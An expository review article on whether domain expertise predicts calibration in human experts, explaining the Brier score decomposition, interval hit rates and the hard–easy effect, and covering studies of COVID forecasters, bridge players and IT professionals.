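# Does domain competence predict calibration in human experts and institutions?

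## What calibration is and how it differs from skill

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the classic definition by example: when a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 30% to many events, about 30% of them occur in the long run. Meteorologists first worked out much of the mathematics, and psychologists and economists now apply the idea to judgments such as doctors' diagnoses and companies' sales forecasts. Skill, by contrast, means getting more answers right or being better at telling apart cases that will turn out differently. People who consult an expert usually want both and tend to assume that one comes with the other. Testing that assumption requires measuring the two separately.

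A survey from April 2020 illustrates the difference. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 UK experts (mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists) and 2,086 UK laypeople for four forecasts. For each, respondents gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The median expert guessed that 30,000 people in the UK would die of Covid-19 by the end of the year, and the median layperson guessed 20,000. The official count was 75,346. The median expert guessed that 9.5 of every 1,000 infected people in the UK would die, and the median layperson guessed 40. A later estimate was 11.8.

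The experts knew more than the laypeople and were much better calibrated, but they were still badly overconfident. A well-calibrated person's 75% ranges should contain the true answer for three of the four questions, on average. The experts' ranges contained it for 1.8, the laypeople's for 0.5, and those of the quarter of laypeople who did best on a numeracy test for 0.7. However, all four questions were about the same pandemic, and the outbreak was worse than most people expected. That one surprise pushed the truth out of many ranges at once, so the experts' shortfall from 75% is weaker evidence of their general calibration than the number of respondents suggests. The gap between the experts and the laypeople is more reliable because both groups faced the same surprise.

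### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual measure of the overall quality of probability forecasts comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grading scheme that gave forecasters no reason to play the system by announcing something other than what they believed. Take the probability a forecaster stated, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The average of these squares over all the forecasts is the Brier score. Zero is perfect and lower is better. (Brier added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale ran from 0 to 2. The version now common counts the event once and runs from 0 to 1.)

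The squaring is what removes the reason to play the system. Suppose the true chance of rain is *p* and the forecaster says *f*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule. The plain distance, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who honestly says 80% has an expected distance of 0.32 from the outcome, while one who claims to be certain has an expected distance of 0.20 and so gains by exaggerating.

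A single score mixes several qualities together, and Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to take it apart:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Researchers compute the parts by grouping forecasts with the same stated probability and finding how often the event happened in each group.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in its group. It is the measure of calibration, and despite the name a large value is bad.
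- Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency. It is large when the forecaster's groups turn out very differently from one another.
- Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself. It depends on the events and is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

Suppose it rains in a city on half of all days, so the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Forecaster A says 50% every day, which matches how often it rains, so A's reliability term is 0. A's days all fall into one group, whose rain frequency equals the city's average, so the resolution is also 0 and A's score is 0.25. Forecaster B says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the other half. It rains on 80% of the "90%" days and on 20% of the "10%" days. B is off by ten points in both groups, so the reliability term is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group's rain frequency is thirty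 points from the city's average, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. B's score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17.

B is the more skilled forecaster but is worse calibrated. B's forecasts are still more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The table adds three variations on B, all with the same ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
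|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B, corrected: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B, certain: 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B, timid: 60% or 40% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Even the version of B who claims certainty every day, and is wrong on one day in five, gets a better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated A. The timid version of B gets the same score as the certain one, although it is underconfident rather than overconfident. A good Brier score is therefore not proof of good calibration, and researchers studying calibration have to look at the reliability term.

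The corrected row also makes the formula easier to understand. Reliability is how much B would gain by correcting the labels (0.17 − 0.16 = 0.01). Resolution is how much the corrected forecasts improve on always quoting the city's average (0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09). Siegert derives the formula this way in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*.

### Calibration without knowledge

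Forecaster A needed to know only the city's average, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather does, and a person who knows nothing about weather can run them (recounted in Foster and Hart, *Calibeating*, 2022). These procedures have to pick forecasts partly at random, because otherwise some sequence of weather could contradict every forecast. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude from this in *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) that calibration alone cannot distinguish real expertise from an uninformative procedure.

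A forecaster can also have knowledge without calibration. Foster and Hart imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and no even day. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days sorts the days perfectly but assigns the wrong probability to both groups. They divide forecasting into two tasks, sorting cases into groups and assigning a probability to each group. Expertise lies in the sorting, and changing the probabilities doesn't affect how good the sorting is.

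Poor calibration is easier for someone else to repair than poor resolution. A client who has kept records and finds that it rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70% can read every future "70%" as "40%". Foster and Hart proved that a version of this works as the forecasts come in. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster said the same thing improves the score, in the long run, by at least as much as miscalibration had worsened it. Relabelling cannot help A, whose wet and dry days are all in one group. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert write that, for forecasting systems in general, statistical correction can fix reliability after the fact but cannot improve resolution. Correction also requires a long record of similar judgments. A patient who sees a surgeon once, or a board that hears one forecast about one merger, has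 no such record and must mostly accept the stated confidence as given.

Calibration still matters because a person deciding how much to bet, insure or stockpile needs the probability itself to be right. But Brier wrote that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are, because the most useful ones are near 0 and 1, and a forecaster may rarely give them.

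### Other ways to measure the gap

Studies report miscalibration in several forms besides Murphy's reliability term. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure in work on AI models, groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, without squaring it. A's ECE is 0 and B's is 0.10. A gets a perfect result by repeating one number, so ECE is not a proper scoring rule and does not measure skill.

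Psychologists more often report overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus the share of judgments that proved correct. If we treat each of B's forecasts as a judgment that the likelier outcome will happen, B is 90% confident and right 80% of the time, so B is overconfident by ten points. Because overconfidence can be positive or negative, errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a person might give half their answers at 90% confidence and get 70% of them right, then give the other half at 70% confidence and get 90% of them right. Their overconfidence would be zero, but their ECE would be 0.20.

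In many experiments, people answer a question and then state the probability that their answer is right, so the event they are forecasting is their own success. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the answers right and says "90%" every time, while a novice gets 50% right and says "50%" every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, neither has any resolution, and their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25. The whole difference comes from the uncertainty term, which depended on the weather in the rain example but here depends on how much each person knows. Skill in such a study can mean getting more answers right or knowing which of one's answers are right. People can be better at the first without being better at the second. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) found that experts were less overconfident overall than non-experts but had similarly low resolution.

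For quantities such as a price or a death toll, researchers usually ask people for a range and measure the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value. (The same term can refer to the share of favoured answers that prove correct.) Ranges stated with 90% confidence should have a hit rate of 90%. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, put the typical hit rate for such ranges in earlier research at 30% to 60%.

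Like calibration generally, the hit rate doesn't measure how informative an estimate is. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of two estimates for a house that sells for $500,000, one of $480,000 to $520,000 and the other of $200,000 to $800,000. Both count as hits, but only the first is useful to a buyer. If the house had sold for $525,000, the narrow range would have been a miss, but many people would still have preferred it. A person could reach a hit rate of exactly 90% by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. A fair assessment therefore also considers how wide the ranges are and how far their midpoints are from the truth, or uses a score that combines the two. Recchia and colleagues used one such score, the continuous ranked probability score, which does roughly for forecasts of a quantity what the Brier score does for forecasts of a yes-or-no event. The experts'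 pooled forecasts scored better than those of the numerate laypeople on all four questions.

Hit rates also depend on how researchers ask the question. In the Covid-19 survey, people gave a best guess before their range. This order tends to keep ranges close to the guess, so it may have caused part of the overconfidence.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers use the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) argued that many contradictions in the research come from treating these errors as one.

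*Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did. A student who believes she got five questions right, but got three, has overestimated. *Overplacement* is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a student believes she got the best score in the class but half the class did better. *Overprecision* is being too sure that a belief is accurate. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty of them scored above five, their beliefs were too precise, even though they expected low scores. The most familiar form of overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow.

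Only overprecision is always a failure of calibration in the strict sense, because it always involves comparing a stated probability, or a range with a probability attached, with what happened. Overestimation is not always such a failure. A student who expects a score of five and gets three has overestimated her score, but she stated no probability to check. Tournament chess provides another example, because every player has a public numerical rating. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2025 study by Patrick Heck and colleagues, who asked about 3,000 players to rate themselves. The players rated themselves 89 points too high, and the weakest players made the largest errors. This shows that they overestimated their ability, but it doesn't show whether a player who feels 70% sure of winning a game wins 70% of such games.

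When people give a probability for each answer, overestimating their total score cannot be distinguished from being too sure of each answer. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer and right on 70% of them has made both errors. Moore and Healy found this design in roughly 74% of studies of overestimation. Most of the evidence on overestimation therefore does concern calibration, but it cannot show which of the two errors people are making.

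Overplacement usually falls outside calibration, since a person can judge their own accuracy perfectly and be wrong about everybody else's. It bears on calibration only when people estimate their probability of beating someone. In one study that Moore and Healy cite, participants on average put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at 6%. If the opponents were evenly matched, the average should have been near 50%, so participants severely underplaced themselves. They may still have overestimated their own scores, because people tend to overestimate how well they did on difficult tasks while underplacing themselves. Both tendencies reverse on easy tasks. For confidence in one's own answers, this pattern is called the hard–easy effect.

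### Who counts as an expert

The term "expert" is also unclear. In *Are experts overconfident?*, Sanchez and Dunning (2023) reviewed research from several disciplines and found that studies defined experts in three ways: by experience, meaning time spent on the task; by performance on tests of knowledge; or by job title or professional degree. Recchia and colleagues defined experts by job title in their Covid-19 survey, choosing the occupations in advance and accepting anyone in the UK who reported holding one.

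Only tested knowledge comes close to competence in the sense of performing well. Under Larrick and Feiler's (2015) definition in *Expertise in Decision Making*, expertise must lead to superior results that a person can reproduce. Their example of what goes wrong without this requirement is an astrologer, who may reason fluently and consistently about the stars but predict nothing. Experience and titles are evidence of competence, but the quality of that evidence varies by field.

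Sanchez and Dunning combined the definitions of expertise with the kinds of overconfidence. Their verdicts were as follows.

| | Experts by experience | Experts by tested knowledge | Experts by title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overprecision | Overprecise | Overprecise | Overprecise |
| Overestimation | Typically overestimate | Mixed results | Typically overestimate |
| Overplacement | Few studies | Tend to underplace themselves | Few studies |

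They added a fourth category from economics, where researchers sometimes infer overconfidence from unwise behaviour or inaccurate predictions. Experts are overconfident by that standard too. This last result is weak evidence about calibration, because a forecaster who isn't overconfident can still make an inaccurate prediction if they lack skill or the event is close to random.

The top row is the review's most direct evidence about calibration, and it shows that experts' ranges are too narrow however researchers select the experts. But Sanchez and Dunning caution that this consistency probably reflects how common overprecision is in everybody, expert or not. The middle row suggests that the definition of expertise matters, because people selected for what they demonstrably knew did not reliably overestimate themselves. Knowledgeable people also tend to underplace themselves relative to their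 peers, which counts against the idea that experts are generally arrogant, though people who do this can still give ranges that are too narrow.

### Why a comparison with novices is necessary

If nearly everyone is overprecise, a study that tests only experts cannot show how expertise affects calibration. McKenzie and colleagues describe research in which professionals in fields including advertising, petroleum and money management gave ranges for quantities in their own fields with 90% or 95% confidence. The ranges contained the truth about 40% to 60% of the time. The professionals were overconfident, but without novices answering the same questions, the result is consistent with expertise increasing overconfidence, having no effect on it, or greatly reducing it.

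Good results are just as ambiguous. In another study that McKenzie and colleagues discuss, professional auditors gave ranges for account balances with 98% confidence, and 93% of the ranges contained the true figure, far better than usual. But that study also had no novices, and the researchers had trained the auditors in detail on how to state probabilities and let them revise their answers. The training may explain the good calibration. For the same reason, the good calibration of weather forecasters, the standard example of well-calibrated experts, does not by itself establish that knowledge of the atmosphere is the cause.

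The novices also have to answer the same questions as the experts, because confidence relative to accuracy shifts with difficulty. Experts tested on hard problems and laypeople tested on easy ones would differ even if expertise had no effect. Brier scores are also misleading when the questions differ. In a desert town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster with no skill who says 10% every day scores 0.09, much better than B's 0.17.

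Even then, the two groups may differ in more than expertise. The experts in the Covid-19 survey were more often men than the laypeople were, and slightly younger. After adjusting for age and sex, Recchia and colleagues still found that experts' ranges contained about 1.3 more of the four outcomes than laypeople's ranges did. Confusion about the task may also explain part of the laypeople's poor results, since some wrote that the instructions were hard to follow. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues used the most numerate quarter of the laypeople for their main comparison. On the question about deaths, 36% of the experts had the true figure inside their ranges, compared with 16% of the numerate laypeople. The experts were still poorly calibrated, because they had claimed 75%.

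## Why better knowledge may or may not bring better calibration

Better knowledge makes people's estimates more accurate and usually makes people more confident in them. Whether calibration improves depends on whether accuracy or confidence increases more. This is clearest when people give their estimates as ranges, because a short formula relates skill and confidence to how often the ranges contain the true value.

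### How often a range contains the truth

Suppose a judge estimates the sale prices of many houses. The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. The judge is therefore right on average, and σ measures skill: the smaller it is, the better. The judge believes that the standard deviation is *s*, which may be wrong. To give a range with 90% confidence, the judge goes *z*·*s* above and below the best guess. Here *z* is 1.645, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. The range contains the true price if the error is smaller than *z*·*s* in either direction. In units of the real standard deviation, that limit is *z*·*s*/σ, so the hit rate is

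*H* = 2Φ(*z*·*s*/σ) − 1,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The hit rate depends only on the ratio *s*/σ. When the ratio is 1, the hit rate is 90%. The table gives some other cases, in thousands of dollars.

| Judge | Real spread σ | Believed spread *s* | 90% range | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 30 | 10 | ±16 | 42% |
| Expert, certainty grows in step with accuracy | 15 | 5 | ±8 | 42% |
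| Expert, certainty stays the same | 15 | 10 | ±16 | 73% |
| Expert, certainty grows faster than accuracy | 15 | 3 | ±5 | 26% |
| Expert, well calibrated | 15 | 15 | ±25 | 90% |
| Veteran with a novice's accuracy | 30 | 5 | ±8 | 22% |

The first expert's errors are half the size of the novice's, but the expert's ranges are also half as wide, so both miss the truth equally often. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared experts with novices. If the expert gave ranges as wide as the novice's, 73% of them would contain the truth. For people who start out overconfident, knowledge improves calibration only if their stated certainty grows more slowly than their accuracy. The well-calibrated expert gives wider ranges than the overconfident novice, so a client who mistook the confidence of narrow ranges for knowledge would choose the novice.

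The formula assumes that the judge's guesses are not consistently too high or too low. If they were too low by one standard deviation on average, even a judge with the correct *s* would have a hit rate of only 74%. Knowledge can therefore also improve calibration by removing a consistent error, even if the person's confidence does not change.

### Leaving out one's own ignorance

One explanation for narrow ranges implies that learning should improve calibration almost automatically. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) asked people about quantities such as the daily commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. The answer is uncertain because commutes differ from worker to worker, and because the person answering doesn't know exactly how long commutes in Philadelphia tend to be. A good forecast allows for both, so it should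 be more spread out than the real commutes are.

In three experiments, people's forecasts were about as spread out as the real quantities. They were overconfident because they had not widened their forecasts to allow for their own ignorance. They were aware of this ignorance but didn't know how to express it in numbers. This suggests that telling people to be more modest may not be enough. Alpert and Raiffa had tried this earlier, begging their participants to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to give wider ranges.

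Suppose, in the formula, that the real quantities have a standard deviation of 10 and people always set *s* to 10. A novice whose guess about the average is typically off by 20 has a total σ of √(10² + 20²), or about 22, and a hit rate of 54%. An expert whose guess is typically off by 5 has a σ of about 11 and a hit rate of 86%. The expert is no better at allowing for ignorance, but has a higher hit rate because there is less of it. Knowing more would not help in this way with a question such as the year of Mozart's birth, where the real outcomes have no spread and all the uncertainty is ignorance.

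### The hard–easy effect

In the most common type of calibration experiment, people choose between two answers (does Finland or Zambia have the larger population?) and state their confidence from 50%, a guess, to 100%. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) traces the hard–easy effect to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff. People were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Many psychologists attributed this to how the mind weighs evidence, but others argued that it is largely a statistical artefact.

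Their argument rests on regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, cases that are extreme on one tend to be closer to average on the other. Suppose a person answers 200 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 easy ones and a 60% chance on each of 100 hard ones. The person senses these chances correctly but one time in five carelessly reports "60%" instead of "90%" or the reverse. Of the 100 answers labelled "90%", 80 come from the easy questions and 20 from the hard ones, so only 84% are right and the person looks overconfident. But if we sort the same answers by difficulty, average confidence on the easy questions is 84% and 90% are right, which looks like underconfidence. On the hard questions, average confidence is 66% and 60% are right. This is a hard–easy effect, even though confidence and accuracy both average 75% over the whole test.

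*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used this idea to reconcile two apparently contradictory lines of research. Researchers who sorted judgments by objective probability had generally found underconfidence, while those who sorted them by stated confidence had found overconfidence. Random error in the reports can produce both results, so people may not have any general tendency to overrate their answers. The miscalibration still matters to anyone who relies on the careless person's "90%" judgments, which are wrong 16% of the time.

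Juslin and colleagues described two further artefacts. The first arises at the ends of the scale, where people who know every answer can only err by stating less than 100% confidence, and people who are guessing can only err by stating more than 50%. The second comes from luck. Suppose four people are each 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run, but on a short test two happen to score 80% and two score 70%. The higher scorers then look underconfident by five points, and the lower scorers look overconfident by five.

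To find out how much of the effect such artefacts explain, Juslin and colleagues collected 130 sets of results from general-knowledge tests. In 35 of these, researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or had not described how. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others. People were therefore overconfident by about one point on the random questions and nine points on the others. Juslin and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that quiz writers like surprising facts, where a normally reliable clue points to the wrong answer.

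Critics had argued that random questions produced less overconfidence in earlier studies because they were easier. Juslin and colleagues compared difficult sets with the same accuracy (65% on average) and still found overconfidence of five points on random questions and ten on selected ones. The way researchers choose questions therefore matters in addition to difficulty. Across 17 random sets from the Juslin group's own laboratory, overconfidence was about six points lower for each additional ten points of accuracy. Correcting for luck and the ends of the scale reduced this difference to two points, with a margin of error that included zero.

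Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed algebraically why the effect is so common. Because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, its covariance with accuracy across a series of tests is

cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy).

The hard–easy effect appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, which is nearly always the case. In Merkle's model, random error in the confidence reports could cancel the effect only if its variance exceeded about 0.15, but estimates from real experiments are 0.015 to 0.03. A person who is perfectly calibrated on every question will show the effect, and so will a student who clicks through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, so finding it is not evidence of how well anyone judges their own knowledge.

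Random error probably does not explain all miscalibration. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) concluded from the literature that it accounts for much, but not all, of the miscalibration in probability judgments. Random error also seems too weak to explain the typical results for ranges. A judge who used half the correct *s* on half of the questions and one and a half times the correct *s* on the rest would have a hit rate of 79%. The hit rates of 30% to 60% that researchers usually find would require much larger random errors or a real tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

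### What this means for comparing experts with novices

The artefact remains even when experts and novices answer the same questions, because those questions are easier for the experts. In the 95 sets of non-random questions, each additional ten points of accuracy went with about seven points less overconfidence. Suppose experts get 75% right and novices get 55%. At that rate, the experts would appear about 14 points less overconfident than the novices even if both groups judged their own knowledge equally well. The exact figure may not apply to experts, since the review excluded questions from people's own professions. If the experts got 95% right, the artefact would make them look underconfident.

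Researchers can remove most of this difference by comparing the groups at equal accuracy. They can give the experts harder questions from the same field until both groups get about 70% right, and then see which group is more overconfident. Luck can distort the matching, so they should match the groups on one set of answers and measure confidence on a fresh set. They should also draw the questions at random from the field, because questions written to catch experts out would make them look overconfident, as trick questions do with anyone.

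Comparing groups at equal accuracy helps show why experts are better calibrated, if they are, but it is not always the right comparison. A patient wants to know whether doctors' confidence can be trusted on the cases doctors usually see. If it can, it matters little to the patient that those cases are easy for doctors.

### Strong impressions from weak evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) offered a psychological explanation for both overconfidence and underconfidence. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight is how credible the writer is. Griffin and Tversky argued that people base their confidence mainly on strength and take too little account of weight.

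Coin tosses illustrate the distinction. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 60% of the time or one that lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there are. Four heads in five tosses and ten heads in seventeen both give a lead of three, so both give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. But 80% heads looks like much stronger evidence than 59% heads. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reported that people were overconfident when a small sample was lopsided and underconfident when a large sample was only slightly lopsided.

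One experiment in that report comes close to comparing more and less knowledgeable judges. Students who didn't know each other talked for five minutes and then played 20 rounds of a game in which they could cooperate or betray. Beforehand, each student predicted their own choices in half of the rounds and the other person's choices in the rest. They were 84% confident about their own choices and right 81% of the time, and 83% confident about the other person's choices but right only 68% of the time. They knew far more about themselves, and this knowledge raised their accuracy while barely raising their confidence. As a result, they were overconfident by 3 percentage points about themselves and 15 about the other person.

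The result resembles that of the expert in the table whose certainty stays the same while accuracy improves, but other explanations are possible. The students controlled their own choices, so they could have made their predictions come true. The hard–easy effect could also explain much of the difference in overconfidence. If overconfidence fell by seven points for every ten-point rise in accuracy, as in the non-random general knowledge tests, the 13-point gap in accuracy would account for about nine of the 12 points.

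The theory implies that expertise can either reduce or increase overconfidence. Experience can add weight, for example when a doctor has seen thousands of similar patients and knows how often each treatment works. If experts underrate that experience, they should be less overconfident than novices, or even underconfident. Knowledge can also add strength without weight. Someone who knows a company's history can construct a persuasive story about next year's share price, even though the price depends mostly on news that nobody has yet. In such fields, the expert could be more overconfident than a novice who has no such story.

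### Not knowing enough to notice mistakes

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave a more direct reason to expect expertise to improve calibration. People often need the same knowledge to produce a right answer and to recognise one. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it without noticing. Across four studies with tests of humour, grammar and logic, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. In the grammar study, the weaker students were also less accurate at grading other people's work.

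According to Wikipedia's article *Dunning–Kruger effect*, mathematical analyses and comparisons across cultures have challenged the effect or the original explanation for it. The statistical objection starts from the fact that the lowest quarter of any group is, by definition, at about the 12th or 13th percentile on average. If everyone guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile, whatever their score, the lowest quarter would overrate themselves by about 50 points and the highest quarter would underrate themselves by about 25. The well-known gap of 50 points would appear even if skilled people had no more insight into their own performance than unskilled people did. Luck adds to the gap, because some people are in the lowest quarter only because they were unlucky on the test.

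This objection does not apply to the grading result, which did not involve self-ratings. But the best-known figure uses percentiles, which compare people with each other, so it measures overplacement rather than calibration. Resolution, the ability to tell which of one's own answers are wrong, is a better test of the mechanism. If expertise helps people recognise errors, experts should have better resolution than novices. Han and Dunning found that experts' resolution was about as low as non-experts', which counts against the mechanism.

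### Regular environments and useful feedback

All of these theories start from knowledge people already have. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when experience produces knowledge at all. The two psychologists came from opposing traditions. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and found that it worked, and others in his tradition had studied nurses who detected infections in newborns before blood tests did. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how well each candidate would do, and he still felt sure about the next one after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

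They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities. They also concluded that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. These conditions for skill determine whether experience can reduce σ, but they do not guarantee that *s* will match it. Where the conditions are not met, people may grow more certain with experience without growing more accurate, like the veteran in the table whose hit rate is 22%.

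People also need feedback on their judgment to learn how much to trust it, and many jobs distort or withhold that feedback. Wright and colleagues retell psychologist Hillel Einhorn's example of a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. They tip badly, and the waiter concludes that the guess was right. Feedback also doesn't help people who ignore it. Willem Wagenaar and Gideon Keren found that blackjack dealers, who saw thousands of hands a week, were no better calibrated than laypeople about how often certain hands occur. Wagenaar and Keren suggested that the dealers had no reason to pay attention.

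Keren, who also studied the calibration of bridge players, added that feedback can teach calibration only when cases are related to one another. A bridge player who often fails in contracts that seemed 80% safe can apply the lesson to the next similar hand. But someone who finds out whether Finland or Zambia has more people learns little about how far to trust their next guess about the age of a cathedral. This is one reason general knowledge tests may underrate what people can learn in a job where similar cases recur.

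Even prompt feedback on related cases may not improve calibration. In experiments where people made fine visual comparisons, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) told participants after every difficult trial whether they had been right. The feedback improved their resolution but not their calibration, so people can get better at telling their good judgments from their bad ones without learning how much confidence to assign to each. A laboratory session is short compared with a career, so the result doesn't rule out slower learning.

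### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about experts.

| Explanation | Experts should be better calibrated when... | Experts should be no better, or worse, when... |
|---|---|---|
| People leave out their own ignorance | real outcomes vary and experts know by how much | all the uncertainty is about a fixed fact |
| Confidence is noisy | the questions are moderately difficult for experts and very hard for novices | both groups are equally accurate |
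| Confidence follows strength and neglects weight | expertise makes the evidence more reliable | expertise adds persuasive detail about cases that depend mostly on chance |
| The unskilled cannot see their errors | they have more of the relevant skill, whatever feedback they get | they are no more skilled than the novices |
| Calibration comes from regularity and feedback | similar cases recur and experts soon learn the results | outcomes are irregular, or feedback is late, missing or distorted |

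Highly skilled people who rarely learn how their judgments turned out can help test whether skill alone produces good calibration. They should be well calibrated if skill itself allows people to see their errors, but not if calibration has to be learned from results. People with modest skill and excellent feedback provide the opposite test, because they could learn to give well-calibrated probabilities by staying close to the average rate of the outcome, even if they could not tell one case from another.

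## Experiments that put the same questions to experts and novices

### Bridge

Tournament bridge should be one of the settings where expertise most improves calibration, because players constantly judge probabilities and learn the results within minutes. Bridge is a card game between two pairs. Each deal begins with an auction, in which the pairs compete to set a contract, the minimum number of tricks (rounds of play) that the winning pair must take. One member of that pair, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards while the other pair tries to defeat the contract. More ambitious contracts score more, so players must judge how likely each one is to succeed without seeing one another's cards.

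Keren (1987), in *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, had 16 tournament players and 28 amateurs play the same deals and state the probability that each contract would succeed. The amateurs' probabilities averaged 10.7 percentage points above the share of contracts that succeeded, while the experts' averaged 4.6 points below it, making the experts slightly underconfident.

More than half of the amateurs' overconfidence came from claims of certainty. They gave a probability of 100% in over 29% of their ratings, but only 78% of those contracts succeeded. Multiplying 29% by the 22-point gap gives about 6.4 points of their total overconfidence. Keren's experts claimed certainty in only 2.5% of their ratings and were right every time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported mistakes similar to the amateurs' in earlier laboratory experiments, where about 20% of the answers people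 called certain were wrong, even though people were willing to risk money on them.

Both groups played the same deals, but they did not forecast exactly the same events. Each table held its own auction and could settle on a different contract, and experts play the cards better. If the experts' contracts succeeded more often, the hard–easy effect alone would have made the experts look less overconfident. The sample was also small. Sixteen players fill only four tables, and the four forecasts at a table concern the same contract, so one lucky card affects all four.

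Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's task with 190 amateurs, who made 2,318 forecasts at four tournaments in Warsaw. About 75% of the contracts they rated as certain or nearly certain succeeded, close to the 78% among Keren's amateurs. But about 40% of the contracts they rated as impossible or very unlikely also succeeded. Forecasts were no more accurate at the two tournaments where the researchers paid prizes based on Brier scores, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the errors. The study supports Keren's finding about amateurs, but it cannot confirm that experts do better because it had no expert group.

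### Ranges from students and IT professionals

McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals the same 40 questions. Half were about the university, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego, and half were about the IT industry, such as how many personal computers companies shipped in 2001. Each group therefore served as experts on one half and novices on the other. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% confident contained the answer, and the researchers told them to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss it.

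In most comparisons of experts and novices, the groups also differ in ways unrelated to expertise. Here, the IT professionals were older than the students and more often men, and they may have been more cautious in general. But a generally cautious group would give wide ranges on both topics. The expert figure averages the students' results on the university with the professionals' results on IT, and the novice figure averages the other two sets of results. Each group contributes equally to both figures, so general differences between the groups largely cancel.

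| Questions | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' midpoints | Experts' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Closer to the truth | Narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Closer to the truth | About as wide |

On the percentage questions, the experts knew more but were almost as overconfident as the novices, and the three-point difference in hit rates could easily be due to chance. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but their ranges were narrower, which lowered it by nearly as much. By the hit-rate formula, both groups' ranges were about a third as wide as they should have been, given the size of their errors.

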